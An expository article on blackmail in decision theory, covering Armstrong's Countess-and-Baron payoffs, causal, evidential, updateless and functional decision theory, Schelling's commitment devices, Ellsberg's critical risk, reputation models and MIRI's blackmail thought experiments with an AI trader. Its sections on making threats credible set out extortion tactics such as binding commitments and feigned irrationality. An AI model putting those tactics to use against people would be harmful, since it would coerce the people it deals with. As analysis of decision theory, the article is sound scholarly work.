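# Blackmail in decision theory: why refusing a threat can look like giving up utility

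## The blackmail problem

In the blackmail problem, a blackmailer threatens to harm a victim unless the victim pays, and the harm would be much worse for the victim than paying. Once the threat has been made, the victim does better by paying. But a blackmailer gains nothing by threatening someone who will refuse, so people who would refuse may never be threatened. Decision theorists disagree about whether this gives a victim who has already been threatened any reason to refuse.

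### The Countess and the Baron

Armstrong (2010), in *The Blackmail Equation*, gave the problem a compact form, which he credited to Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The Countess of Rectitude has had an affair with Baron Chastity, and the Baron now tells her that he will reveal it unless she gives him money. Exposure would ruin them both. Armstrong put numbers on the four ways in which this can end:

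| | Countess pays | Countess refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Baron stays silent | Baron 10, Countess −10 | Baron 0, Countess 0 |
| Baron reveals the affair | Baron −90, Countess −110 | Baron −100, Countess −100 |

The numbers are utilities, which measure how much each party wants an outcome, with 0 for the outcome in which nobody has paid or told. Payment lowers the Countess's utility by 10 and raises the Baron's by 10. Exposure lowers each party's utility by 100, whether or not she pays, so the worst outcome for the Countess is to pay and have the affair exposed anyway. Under the Baron's threat, he tells if she refuses and keeps quiet if she pays, which rules out that outcome. This is one of four plans that Armstrong lists for him.

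Suppose the Countess believes him. She loses 10 if she pays and 100 if she refuses, so she pays. The Baron never has to carry out the threat, which would have hurt him as much as her.

The Baron would have had no reason to threaten the Countess if he had foreseen a refusal. If she refuses, he either exposes her and loses 100, or backs down and stays at 0. He gains from the threat only if she pays. If he had known that she would refuse, she would have kept both her money and her secret. A Countess who reasons sensibly once she has been threatened ends up poorer, because the Baron can predict that she will pay.

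Academic philosophers know this as one of several cases in which it would be better to be irrational. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* gives a version in which Stormy has found out about an indiscretion of Donald's. If Donald refuses to pay and exposes her as a blackmailer, his indiscretion comes out too and both of them suffer, so he does better to pay hush money. Stormy knows this and blackmails him. She only needs to know that Donald will do what is best for him, so the case doesn't require her to be a mind-reader.

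Refusing is easy to justify if the blackmailer will come back for more, or if it would deter other blackmailers later. The puzzle becomes hard only when neither reason applies, as in Schwarz's version. There, a single payment ends the matter and the victim is certain never to be in a similar position again, so refusing is useless as a signal.

In these discussions, "blackmail" covers any threat to harm someone unless they comply, which is broader than its ordinary meaning. *Blackmail / Extortion*, a short reference entry by Ravid and Raemon on the discussion forum LessWrong, keeps "blackmail" for threats to publish information and "extortion" for the general practice of threatening people to get something out of them, but adds that writers often treat the two together. The difference hardly matters for decision theory, because the Countess would face the same choice if the Baron threatened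 to burn down her stables, provided the losses were the same. Whether blackmail should be a crime is a separate debate. A law affects the Countess's problem only by changing the payoffs, for instance by adding a prison sentence to what the Baron risks.

### Expected utility, policies and predictors

So far the Countess has been certain that the Baron will carry out his threat. If she is unsure, she should compare the expected utilities of refusing and paying. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose she thinks there is a 75% chance that he will expose her if she refuses. Refusing then has an expected utility of 0.75 × (−100) + 0.25 × 0 = −75. Paying has a utility of −10, provided he keeps his side of the bargain, so she should still pay. With these utilities, she should refuse only if the chance of exposure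 is below 10%.

A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does in each situation it might face. The Countess's policy might be to pay if she is threatened, or to refuse. She may never be threatened, so she could hold either policy all her life without having to act on it. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, describe policies as "mappings from observations to actions", so a policy can depend on anything the agent learns.

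MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, objected to judging choices by one's earlier beliefs. By that standard, someone who once expected she would prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus would have to order avocado even after tasting both and preferring hummus. Abram Demski, who works on the theories MacAskill was attacking, replied in the comments that the best policy by her earlier beliefs is to order whichever sandwich she turns out to like. He is right about the sandwiches, but blackmail is harder because the victim's policy affects what she will observe, since the Baron threatens only people who would pay.

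He can do so only if he can tell them apart. The Baron is a predictor, meaning a party who forecasts an agent's choice and acts on the forecast. In Armstrong's formal version, each party can read the other's decision procedure, so the Baron makes no mistakes. Other writers give the predictor an accuracy, *a*, the probability that he forecasts the choice correctly. In the examples that Yudkowsky and Soares use most, the predictor has been right 99% of the time, so *a* = 0.99. If a Baron with that accuracy faces a hundred Countesses who would all refuse, he mistakes one of them, on average, for a payer. He threatens her, and ruins her if he carries out the threat, but he doesn't threaten the other ninety-nine. Whether these hundred do better in total than a hundred who would pay depends on *a* and on how much a Countess loses by being ruined and by paying.

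An accuracy below 1 also keeps the puzzle coherent. If the Baron never made a mistake, a Countess who would refuse could never receive a threat from him, and it is unclear what advice to give someone in a situation that cannot occur. Schwarz therefore makes his blackmailer extremely reliable but not infallible.

### Four decision theories

Most of the argument about blackmail is between supporters of four theories. Causal and evidential decision theory are the established rivals in academic philosophy. Updateless and functional decision theory are newer and come largely from LessWrong and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

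Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot affect. An outcome's probability may depend on the act, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* specifies that this dependence must be causal, not merely evidential.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act that has the highest expected utility conditional on her doing it. To calculate this, she adds the act to what she already believes and updates her probabilities. As MacAskill notes, every correlation between the act and the rest of the world then counts, whether or not the act is the cause.

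Under updateless decision theory (UDT), which goes back to Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), an agent follows the policy that is best according to the probabilities she held before any observation. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* contrasts this with CDT and EDT, under which the agent picks the act that is best according to her beliefs when she acts.

An agent following functional decision theory (FDT) chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure everywhere that output matters, including in other people's predictions of it. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) say that an FDT agent compares possible outputs of her decision function, whereas CDT and EDT agents compare physical acts.

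FDT and UDT overlap a good deal. Demski understood FDT as an umbrella term for a family of theories, of which UDT is a more concrete example.

Yudkowsky and Soares write CDT, EDT and FDT as readings of a single formula. For an agent who has observed *x*, the expected utility of an act *d* is

$$EU(d) = \sum_j P(d \hookrightarrow o_j;\, x)\; U(o_j)$$

where the $o_j$ are the possible outcomes, $U(o_j)$ is the utility of each, and the hooked arrow stands for "if the agent did *d*, this outcome would follow". The dispute is over the arrow. For EDT it is ordinary conditional probability. For CDT one imagines changing the act, lets the change spread to whatever the act causes, and leaves everything else as it was. For FDT one imagines changing the output of the decision procedure instead, and lets the change spread to everything that depends on that output, an accurate forecast included.

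In the Countess's case, *x* is the arrival of the threat. Under CDT and EDT, conditioning on *x* rules out every outcome in which the Baron made no threat, so if she is sure he will keep his word, she has only −10 and −100 to compare. In LessWrong's version of UDT, she evaluates a policy instead of the act *d* and does not condition on *x*, so her calculation again includes the 0 she gets if nobody threatens her. An FDT agent reaches much the same result differently. She uses *x* to identify which output of her procedure is in question, but she can still reason that if this output had been different, the Baron would probably have behaved differently too.

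### Act, policy and disposition

People who argue about the Countess are sometimes answering different questions, and the answers can differ. One person may be asking which act is best for her now, another which policy is best, and a third which disposition she should want to have.

Once the threat has arrived, the victim can pay or refuse, and Schwarz thinks nothing else is relevant to what she should do: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." In his example, paying one dollar would save the victim from ruin, and he calls it insane not to pay. He accepts that she would probably have escaped the threat if she were a different kind of person, but he thinks this doesn't help her now.

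A policy, by contrast, covers all the ways events might have gone, including those in which the Baron stays at home. Yudkowsky and Soares give an example in which the best act and the best policy differ for the same agent. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both herself and her victim. She has written a program that will publish it, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them, unless the victim wires her $1,000 within a day. She starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Agents who follow CDT or EDT pay once the program is running, but beforehand they would spend money on a binding commitment to refuse. Their values are the same at both times, and they calculate correctly both times.

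A disposition is a lasting trait, so it affects more than a policy for a single problem would. A Countess who has made herself into someone who never gives in will also be unyielding in her other dealings, where she may miss some good bargains. The value of the disposition therefore depends on whom she deals with. MacAskill makes this point about decision theories in general, using the extreme example of a world in which people burn followers of FDT at the stake, where nobody would want their daughter to follow FDT. Schwarz suggests that pride is another way to become someone who refuses. A Donald who would rather see himself and Stormy both ruined than submit has different utilities from the original Donald, so refusing is the best act for him under CDT or any other theory.

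Philosophers were arguing about how these judgements bear on one another before anyone had proposed UDT or FDT. David Gauthier held, in an early statement of his view, that if people have acquired a disposition because they reasonably believed it would make their lives go better, then it is rational for them to act on it. Parfit (2001) rejected this. A disposition can be in someone's interests, and rational to acquire, and still be irrational to act on. Among his examples were dispositions to fulfil one's threats and to ignore the threats of others, and he remarked that it would be best merely to appear to have them. (A Baron who can read the Countess's actual reasoning closes off that last option.)

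MacAskill defends a similar view with a different argument. One can apply CDT to acts, characters or rules, and the verdicts may differ. In blackmail cases, he can therefore say that paying is the right act but that a refuser is the right sort of person to be. He compares the standard for winning a game of chess, which is checkmate, with advice that helps a player win, such as not bringing the queen out early. Following good advice can still lead to a poor move in a particular game.

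He complains that Yudkowsky and Soares shift between such standards when they claim that FDT agents get more utility. Sometimes they seem to mean utility over a whole life, sometimes the average over many repetitions of one dilemma, and sometimes an expected utility without saying at what point the agent expects it. Demski replied that the intended measure, at least for UDT, is a policy's expected utility, calculated with the probabilities that hold at the start of the problem, before anyone has observed anything. This standard is definite enough to answer the charge of vagueness, but it evaluates policies. Schwarz and MacAskill dispute whether a UDT agent is right to let the best policy determine what she does once she has received the threat.

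## How a threat gains its force

So far the Countess has mostly believed the Baron's threat. But exposing her would gain him nothing and leave him 100 worse off, so she has good reason to doubt that he would do it.

### Credibility and backward induction

The Baron first threatens the Countess or leaves her alone, she then pays or refuses, and finally he reveals the affair or stays silent. Game theorists solve such games by backward induction. They work out what the last player would do in each position he might reach, assume that everyone foresees it, and then do the same for the previous move.

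The Baron moves last. If the Countess has refused, he gets −100 by exposing her and 0 by keeping quiet. If she has paid, he gets −90 by exposing her and 10 by keeping quiet. Either way he keeps quiet. The Countess can foresee this, so she refuses to pay 10 for a silence she would get anyway. The Baron can foresee her refusal, so he gains nothing by threatening her. Game theorists say that a threat like his is not credible.

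The order of moves matters. Suppose each of them had chosen a complete plan at the outset and could never revise it. If the Baron's plan is to expose her only if she refuses, and hers is to pay, neither could do better by changing plans alone. Game theorists call such a pair a Nash equilibrium. Backward induction rules this one out, because the Baron would abandon his plan if she ever refused. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, argues that reducing games to a single choice of plans, a habit that goes back to John von Neumann, tended to hide questions of timing and information. He credits the economist Thomas Schelling with showing how much those questions matter.

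The Baron's difficulty is a general one. In *Extortion and trade negotiations*, a threat counts as a true threat only if the blackmailer would be worse off carrying it out than letting it drop. If a newspaper had offered the Baron a fortune for the story, he would want to sell it anyway, and telling the Countess so would only inform her of his plans. Something other than the blackmailer's interest in carrying out a true threat must therefore make it credible.

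### Binding oneself

Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), later a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), explained where that support could come from. In one of its examples, a union threatens a costly strike unless wages rise by a few cents. The union has no incentive to strike over so little, either before or after the employer answers. But it does have an incentive to bind itself to striking if the employer refuses, because the threat alone may win the raise without a strike.

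Suppose the Baron gives a lawyer a sealed letter, with irrevocable instructions to publish it on Friday unless the Countess has paid. The Baron no longer has a decision to make if she refuses. The Countess now makes the last choice in the game, between −10 and −100. Schelling compares this with the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", which concerns who was last able to prevent an accident. A driver who speeds up until he can't stop leaves that chance to the other driver, who must give way if he realises the first can't stop. The blackmailer in Yudkowsky and Soares's example does much the same by starting a program that will publish the information without her.

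The Baron could also keep the choice open but make backing down worse for himself. After a refusal, silence is worth 100 more to him than exposure, so he has to arrange to lose more than 100 by backing down. He might stake his reputation, or sign a contract with a third party that imposes a heavy penalty if he backs down. Schelling also suggests using an agent who is paid to carry out threats and bears none of the further losses. A threatener who can't do any of this can bluff about what he would lose, or pretend to be so vengeful that he doesn't care, though Schelling remarks that this is easiest for people who really are vengeful.

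People who expect threats can use similar devices. Schelling notes that police officers carried numbered tickets that they couldn't erase, so an officer who wrote down the licence number before speaking to the driver had put himself beyond the driver's threats. Some trucks had signs saying that the driver couldn't control the alarm and lock. A racketeer can't sell protection to a customer he never finds at home. All of these work only if the victim acts early enough. Once the blackmailer has committed himself, Schelling says, it does the victim no good to turn stubborn or leave town. (If both have committed themselves by then, they both suffer, and it is a further question whose commitment will usually come first.)

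### The Baron's four tactics

In *The Blackmail Equation*, Armstrong assumes that the Baron can commit himself and asks what he would commit to. Armstrong uses "tactic" to mean a rule for what the Baron does if the Countess pays and what he does if she refuses. With two possible responses in each case, he has four tactics. The Countess can only pay or refuse, and she chooses whichever is better for her given his tactic.

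| Baron's tactic | Countess gets if she pays | Countess gets if she refuses | Her best reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-blackmail: reveal if she pays, stay silent if she refuses | −110 | 0 | Refuse | Baron 0, Countess 0 |
| Blabbermouth: reveal whatever she does | −110 | −100 | Refuse | Baron −100, Countess −100 |
| Not-a-word: stay silent whatever she does | −10 | 0 | Refuse | Baron 0, Countess 0 |
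| Blackmail: stay silent if she pays, reveal if she refuses | −10 | −100 | Pay | Baron 10, Countess −10 |

Only the last tactic gets the Baron any money, so he adopts it. Under Blabbermouth, he also talks if the Countess refuses, but that tactic fails because paying him wouldn't keep him quiet. She will pay only if she believes both that he will talk if she refuses and that he won't if she pays.

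Armstrong concludes that it doesn't matter how terrible the Baron's threat is, since he never has to carry out a threat that works. The Baron could promise to reveal the affair, burn down his palace and then boil himself in tar, and he would be no worse off as long as he could still commit himself to all this. Schelling had similarly argued that a threat large enough to succeed is too large only if its size makes the victim stop believing it, as a threat to destroy a city over a parking offence would. In his later work *The Art of Commitment*, he calls it a paradox of deterrence that the harm to the threatener need not make a critical difference if the other party believes the threat.

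The argument assumes that she will certainly pay. If there is some chance that she won't, a committed Baron is making a bet in which he wins 10 if she pays and loses 100 if she refuses. Let *r* be the probability of a refusal. The threat is worth making only if

$$10(1-r) - 100r > 0, \quad \text{so} \quad r < \tfrac{1}{11}.$$

A refusal chance of about 9% is therefore enough to deter the Baron. This threshold depends heavily on how much the blackmailer would lose by carrying out the threat. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on the conditions under which threats are feasible, gives an example in which Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice can press a button that destroys all of Bob's money at a cost of $500 to herself, and she demands $1,000 for not pressing it. If she has committed to pressing it when Bob refuses, she comes out ahead on average as long as the chance that he refuses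 is below two-thirds. Alice can therefore expect to profit from threatening people she knows little about, whereas the Baron has to be fairly sure that his victim will give in.

### Who takes whose choice as given

In Armstrong's model, the Baron can be sure how the Countess will respond because both are short programs with access to each other's code. The Baron's program first checks whether the Countess would treat his tactic as fixed. If she would, it computes her reply to each of the four tactics and selects the tactic with the best result for him. The Countess's program computes which tactic he will select, treats it as fixed, and selects her best reply.

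Armstrong, using Yudkowsky's term, calls the Baron's position a "superior epistemic vantage". The term is a little misleading, since the Countess could find out anything the Baron knows. Each predicts the other correctly, but only the Baron considers how the other would respond to each possible tactic. Being better informed might even hurt the Countess. *Factors of extortion scenarios* reports an argument that the worse predictor has the advantage, because the better predictor can verify the other's commitments and has to take them into account.

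The Baron and the Countess can't both be in this position, because each would have to be right that the other takes his or her tactic as given. But a third person could be in this position with the Baron. Armstrong gives the Countess a brother, the Archduke of Respectability, who will shoot the Baron if he adopts the blackmail or blabbermouth tactic. If the Baron takes the Archduke's rule as given, he does best to pick one of the other two tactics, and the Countess keeps her money.

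The model shows how one sort of victim loses to one sort of blackmailer, but it doesn't settle whether a rational Countess would be that sort of victim. Armstrong says that the two programs choose rationally against each other but are incomplete, and that they may do badly, or run forever, against other kinds of agent. The Countess pays because Armstrong wrote her program to take the Baron's tactic as given. If he had written it to refuse whatever the Baron did, the Baron would have read it, found that blackmail now gave him −100, and left her alone.

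### Critical risk

Few blackmailers can prove that they have bound themselves, and they may not need to. Daniel Ellsberg, an economist who later became famous for leaking the Pentagon Papers, worked on this in a series of public lectures in Boston in 1959. His main idea, which he called the critical risk, is the probability at which a victim should be indifferent between giving in and resisting. Suppose that paying costs the victim *c*, that the harm costs *h*, and that the blackmailer will carry out the threat with probability *p* if the victim refuses. Paying has a utility of −*c*, and refusing has an expected utility of −*ph*. The victim should pay if

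$$p > \frac{c}{h}.$$

The Countess's critical risk is 10/100, the 10% used in her earlier calculation. Bob's is the same, since Alice demands $1,000 to spare him a $10,000 loss. The formula also gives the most a blackmailer can ask. If the Countess thinks the chance of exposure is 75%, she should be willing to pay up to 75, so the Baron can demand more if he makes his threat more credible.

The formula assumes that payment guarantees silence. If there is a probability *k* that the Baron will talk even after taking her money, paying has an expected utility of −10 − 100*k*, and the Countess should pay only if *p* exceeds *k* by more than 0.1. With a 5% chance of betrayal, she should hold out unless the chance of exposure after a refusal is above 15%. A blackmailer who seems unstable may make his threat more believable, but the same instability makes people doubt that he will keep quiet once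 they have paid.

In *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion*, Casselman retells Ellsberg's example of a bank robbery in New York in December 1958. A "little old lady" put a glass of colourless liquid on the counter and passed the teller a note. It said that the glass held acid, that she would throw it in his face if he didn't fill a bag with banknotes, and that two men with her would make sure somebody got shot. He gave her $3,420. Casselman puts the damage at 0 if the teller resists and nothing happens, 20 if he complies, and 100 if he resists and she carries out the threat. The critical risk is then 20/100, so he should hand over the money if he thinks the chance that she will carry out the threat is greater than one in five.

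By backward induction, the teller could have refused. Tim Harford pointed out in a column, *The art of blackmail* (InvestSMART, 2013), that throwing the acid would have gained the robber nothing and lengthened her prison sentence, so she would have done better to walk out and try another bank. But she was robbing a bank with a glass of acid, which suggested that she might not reason like other people and so raised *p*. The money wasn't the teller's own, which lowered *c*. Both facts made him more likely to comply. When police arrested her during a later robbery, the glass turned out to contain tap water.

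Ellsberg's printed lecture *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968) describes four ways to make a costly threat plausible. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, stake something he will lose if he backs down, make the victim unsure what would be rational for the threatener to do, or appear irrational. He may actually be irrational, as Ellsberg thought Hitler was. The first two are Schelling's kind of commitment. The others change the victim's beliefs without changing the threatener's real incentives, and even a small doubt can be enough. If the Countess is almost sure that the Baron is sensible and would back down, but thinks there is a 12.5% chance that he is spiteful enough to ruin them both, she should still pay.

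Ellsberg applied the same reasoning to nuclear war in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960). The critical risk is the probability of an American attack at which Soviet leaders would be indifferent between waiting and striking first. It equals their loss from striking first divided by their loss from waiting and being hit, with both losses measured from the outcome in which there is no war. The first strike corresponds to the Countess's payment, since each is a loss accepted to avoid a larger one. Ellsberg wanted American planners to keep the critical risk high, so that an ambiguous warning wouldn't be enough to make an attack look sensible to Soviet leaders.

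Nobody can measure these utilities with much precision. Ellsberg concluded that successful blackmail is an art because it depends on subjective estimates. Carlson and Dacey (2008), in *The Sensitivity of Critical Risk Values to Small Changes*, studied models of deterrence based on prospect theory, in which people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. They found that very small changes in a model's numbers can reverse a challenger's decision about whether to make a threat. The critical risk still shows what a blackmailer has to achieve, which is to get the victim's estimate above *c*/*h*.

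### Reputation

A victim whose estimate is well above the critical risk can still have a good causal reason to refuse if other blackmailers are watching. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, the strongest such effect of giving in is that it encourages others to try, so giving in to a demand for $10,000 may cost the victim far more than $10,000. The essay suggests that this may explain why so many people feel strongly that one shouldn't give in. If so, the feeling is a poor guide when there will be no further threats.

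Backward induction does not easily support refusing a threat to build a reputation, even though reputation seems an obvious reason to refuse. Reinhard Selten showed why in *The Chain Store Paradox* (1978). A chain store has branches in twenty towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival does, the chain can share the market or start a price war that hurts them both. It seems that the chain should fight the first few rivals to deter the rest. But in the twentieth town no rivals remain to deter, so the chain will share the market there. Everyone can foresee this, so a fight in the nineteenth town would deter nobody, and the chain will share that market too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so the chain never fights. Selten accepted the logic but admitted that he would fight anyway in the chain's place.

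A victim who faces twenty blackmailers, one after another, has the same problem. She will pay the last one, since she has no later blackmailers to deter. The nineteenth can predict this, so he knows that refusing him would not deter the twentieth and that she will pay him too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier blackmailer, back to the first.

Kreps and Wilson, in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982), found that the argument fails if the rivals think there is even a small chance that the chain is a "tough" type that prefers to fight. An ordinary chain can then profit by behaving as a tough one would. Milgrom and Roberts, in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (1982), similarly found that a price war that would be a mistake in isolation can be rational against early rivals, because it creates a reputation that keeps later ones out.

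Consider a milder threat than the Baron's, which makes the mechanism easier to see. If the victim pays, she loses 10 and the blackmailer gains 10. If she refuses, he is committed to carrying out the threat, and she loses 15 and he loses 10. A blackmailer therefore breaks even on average if the chance of refusal is one half. Twenty blackmailers approach her in turn, each knowing what happened to those before him. They all start out believing there is a one in a thousand chance that she is stubborn, meaning that she would never pay anyone.

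An ordinary victim will pay the last blackmailer, so he stays away only if he thinks the victim is at least 50% likely to be stubborn. An ordinary victim who refuses the blackmailer before him loses 5 more than if she had paid, but she may save 10 next time if the last blackmailer then thinks she is stubborn. If ordinary victims always refused the earlier blackmailer, the last one would learn nothing from a refusal about which kind of victim he faced. In equilibrium, therefore, an ordinary victim refuses just often enough that the last blackmailer, after seeing a refusal, thinks she is 50% likely to be stubborn.

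By Bayes' rule, if the probability that she is stubborn is *p* beforehand and the total probability of a refusal is *r*, then the probability that she is stubborn after a refusal is *p*/*r*. This equals one half when *r* = 2*p*. The second-to-last blackmailer therefore faces a refusal with probability 2*p*, and he stays away if that is above one half, which happens when *p* is above 1/4. With three blackmailers left the threshold is 1/8, and it halves with each additional blackmailer. With ten left it is 1/1024, which is below one in a thousand. So the first eleven blackmailers don't make a threat, although each is 99.9% sure that the victim is ordinary. She would be certain to refuse a threat from any of the first ten, to protect her reputation. She would refuse the eleventh only about 51% of the time, but that is just enough to deter him.

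The Countess would need a longer series. Refusing leaves her 90 worse off than paying, and each later blackmailer she deters saves her 10, so she has to deter ten before she comes out ahead. She is unlikely to meet that many, because she has only one affair to hide.

The blackmailer can also use reputation. Schelling observed that someone who deals repeatedly with the same party can point out that carrying out a threat would help make his later threats believable. If the Baron blackmails people for a living, he may have an ordinary incentive to ruin the Countess as an example to his other victims.

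Decision theorists remove all of this by stipulating that the encounter happens once and that nobody else will ever learn of it. The Baron then has no audience either, so they also have to give the Countess another reason to believe him, such as the lawyer's letter or a program he can't stop. Her position is like that of a victim facing the last of the twenty blackmailers. Even in Kreps and Wilson's model, an ordinary victim pays at that point, because her refusal can no longer cause anyone to leave her alone. The Countess's refusal could only have helped her through the Baron's forecast, which he made before he decided to threaten her.

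## Calculating the choice after the threat and before it

In a single encounter that nobody else learns about, refusing can help the Countess only if the Baron predicts that she will refuse. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) devised two examples in which the outcome depends on such a prediction.

### Counterfactual Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe an artificial agent that has grown rich by trading on the stock market. A researcher has obtained the agent's source code and can use it to predict perfectly what the agent will do. The researcher has also written a computer virus that would crash the market and cost the researcher and the agent at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus would lie dormant for a day, and the agent could stop it only by wiring the researcher $100 million within that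 day. The researcher would send the agent this demand with proof that the virus is in place. But the researcher is very risk-averse and will release the virus only if quite sure that the agent will pay.

Once the message has arrived, a CDT agent holds fixed whatever its choice can't affect, including the release of the virus. It can lose $100 million by paying or at least $150 million by refusing, so it pays. An EDT agent also pays, because after conditioning on the message it compares the same two outcomes. The researcher can work this out from the source code, and so releases the virus.

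Knowing exactly how the researcher made the prediction doesn't change the CDT agent's calculation. According to *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), a CDT agent supposes that its actions can vary while every prediction about it stays the same, even if the predictor can inspect its decision process. So when it imagines refusing, it imagines that the researcher released the virus and that the prediction was wrong.

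Suppose the agent's programmers can decide how it will respond to such demands before the researcher has the code. If they build an agent that always pays, the researcher will release the virus and the agent will lose $100 million, but an agent that never pays will be left alone and lose nothing. Soares and Fallenstein point out that CDT favours building the agent that refuses, because at this stage the programmers' choice causally affects what the researcher does later. A CDT agent that expected the blackmail could make the same calculation, and would pay any amount below $100 million to bind itself to refuse.

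An FDT agent makes this earlier calculation even after it has received the message. It reasons that if its decision procedure output "refuse", the researcher would have predicted this and there would be no virus. If the procedure output "pay", the agent would lose $100 million. It therefore refuses. A UDT agent picks the best policy, which is to refuse on seeing the virus, and then follows it.

Soares and Fallenstein note that a modified CDT agent would also refuse if it chose among policies, rather than acts, by their causal effects. They use a variant called Retro Blackmail to show where this modification fails. In this variant, the researcher first gets a copy of the agent's original source code. The agent then has a chance to rewrite itself so that it would refuse, before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. The researcher knows about this chance and has to predict what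 the agent will do with it.

A CDT agent turns the chance down because the researcher is studying the old code, and nothing the agent does now can change what that code implies. If the researcher is going to release the virus anyway, an agent that has bound itself to refuse will lose $150 million instead of $100 million. An agent certain of the release would even pay $49 million to prevent the change, since it would still come out $1 million ahead. So a CDT agent wants to commit itself before a threat only while the commitment can still cause a different forecast.

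### Mechanical Blackmail

The blackmailer with the incriminating program comes from Yudkowsky and Soares's Mechanical Blackmail problem. Once the program is running, the victim must wire the blackmailer $1,000 or lose $1,000,000. The blackmailer is a perfect predictor, and she starts the program if and only if she predicts that the victim would pay after receiving her letter.

Yudkowsky and Soares give the letter to three victims: Carl, who follows CDT, Eve, who follows EDT, and Fiona, who follows FDT. Carl and Eve each compare a loss of $1,000 with a loss of $1,000,000, and they pay. Fiona compares two suppositions about what her decision procedure outputs when she receives such a letter:

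- If the output is "pay", she will almost certainly receive the letter, but she will almost certainly not lose the million. She expects to lose $1,000.
- If the output is "refuse", she would almost certainly lose the million if the letter came, but it will almost certainly not come. She expects to lose about nothing.

She therefore refuses. Since the blackmailer foresees this, Fiona never gets the letter at all, and her refusal costs her nothing.

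The case is harder for her if the blackmailer can make mistakes. Suppose there is a probability of 0.0009 that the blackmailer wrongly takes a refuser for a payer. Fiona would then lose 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average by refusing, against $1,000 by paying. She still refuses, and she does so even with the letter in her hand, although she knows that the blackmailer sent it by mistake and that she is about to lose a million dollars. (Critics such as Schwarz find this absurd, an objection that needs a discussion of its own.)

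Fiona changes her mind when the error rate reaches 0.1%, because refusing then costs $1,000 on average, the same as paying. Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.011% as an example of an error rate at which she would pay. This looks like a slip for 0.11%, since at 0.011% refusing would cost her only $110 on average.

Fiona would switch from refusing to paying even if the blackmailer wrongly threatened only 1% of refusers, which is the error rate of the paper's usual predictors. Refusing would then lose her $10,000 on average, ten times what she would lose by paying.

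### Comparing the two policies

The same comparison works for any numbers. Let *c* be the victim's loss if she pays and *d* her loss if she refuses, which is the harm that Ellsberg's formula called *h*. Let *q*₁ be the probability that the blackmailer threatens a victim whose policy is to pay, and *q*₂ the probability that he threatens one whose policy is to refuse. Without a threat she loses nothing. The two policies are then worth

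$$V(\text{pay}) = -q_1 c \qquad \text{and} \qquad V(\text{refuse}) = -q_2 d.$$

Refusing is the better policy when *q*₂*d* is less than *q*₁*c*. If payers face any risk at all, this is the same as

$$\frac{q_2}{q_1} < \frac{c}{d}.$$

The left side is the probability of a threat under a policy of refusing, divided by its probability under a policy of paying. The right side is the payment divided by the harm. For the Countess, the right side is 10/100, so she should adopt a policy of refusing if it makes a threat less than one-tenth as likely as it would be under a policy of paying.

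The frequency of blackmail makes no difference. If only one Countess in a thousand has a secret the Baron could discover, both probabilities shrink by a factor of a thousand and their ratio stays the same.

The choice after the threat is a special case of this comparison. A victim who takes the threat as given sets both probabilities to 1, so their ratio is 1, and refusing is better only if it costs less than paying. Carl and Eve reason this way. In Retro Blackmail, the CDT agent doesn't yet know whether a threat will come, but it believes its present choice can't affect how likely one is. It therefore uses the same unknown probability on both sides, and the ratio is again 1. An FDT agent does the same arithmetic in all these cases but uses two different probabilities, even when it has already seen the threat.

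A victim choosing a policy before any threat can also use Ellsberg's critical risk, *c*/*d*. She multiplies *p*, the probability that the blackmailer will carry out the threat, by *q*₂/*q*₁ and compares the result with *c*/*d*. The adjustment is needed because the blackmailer can only carry out a threat he has made. The Countess's critical risk is 10%, so after a threat, a 75% chance of exposure is enough to make her pay. But if the Baron threatens refusers only a tenth as often as payers, the 75% falls to 7.5%, and refusing is the better policy.

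### How accurate the blackmailer has to be

To put numbers on *q*₁ and *q*₂, one needs a model of the blackmailer. Suppose he makes a threat exactly when he predicts payment, and that his forecasts have the same accuracy *a* for payers and refusers. He then threatens a payer with probability *a*, when he is right about her, and a refuser with probability 1 − *a*, when he is wrong. Refusing is the better policy if

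$$(1-a)\,d < a\,c, \quad \text{so} \quad a > \frac{d}{c+d}.$$

The last two columns of the table give the average losses when he is right 99% of the time.

| Case | Loss from paying | Loss from refusing | Refusing is better if *a* exceeds | Payer's average loss at 99% | Refuser's average loss at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual Blackmail | $100 million | $150 million | 0.6 | $99 million | $1.5 million |
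| The Countess | 10 | 100 | about 0.909 | 9.9 | 1 |
| Mechanical Blackmail | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | about 0.999 | $990 | $10,000 |

If a hundred Countesses would all refuse and the Baron is 99% accurate, he ruins one of them on average, for a total loss of 100. A hundred who would pay lose 990 in total, because he collects 10 from each of ninety-nine. If his accuracy falls to 90%, the refusers lose 1,000 because he ruins ten of them, while the payers lose only 900, so the Countesses should pay.

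In Counterfactual Blackmail, the virus would cost the agent at least $150 million, and the researcher demands two-thirds of that minimum. Because the demand is so large relative to the minimum loss, refusing is the better policy at that loss even if the researcher is a rather poor forecaster. If the crash would cost the agent $1 billion, refusing would be the better policy only if the researcher were right more than about 91% of the time.

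Choosing a policy instead of an act therefore supports "never pay" only if the blackmailer's threats respond strongly enough to the victim's policy. The more the harm exceeds the payment, the stronger that response has to be. The entry *Updateless decision theories* in Arbital, an online reference work, claims only that such theories "resist simple forms of blackmail".

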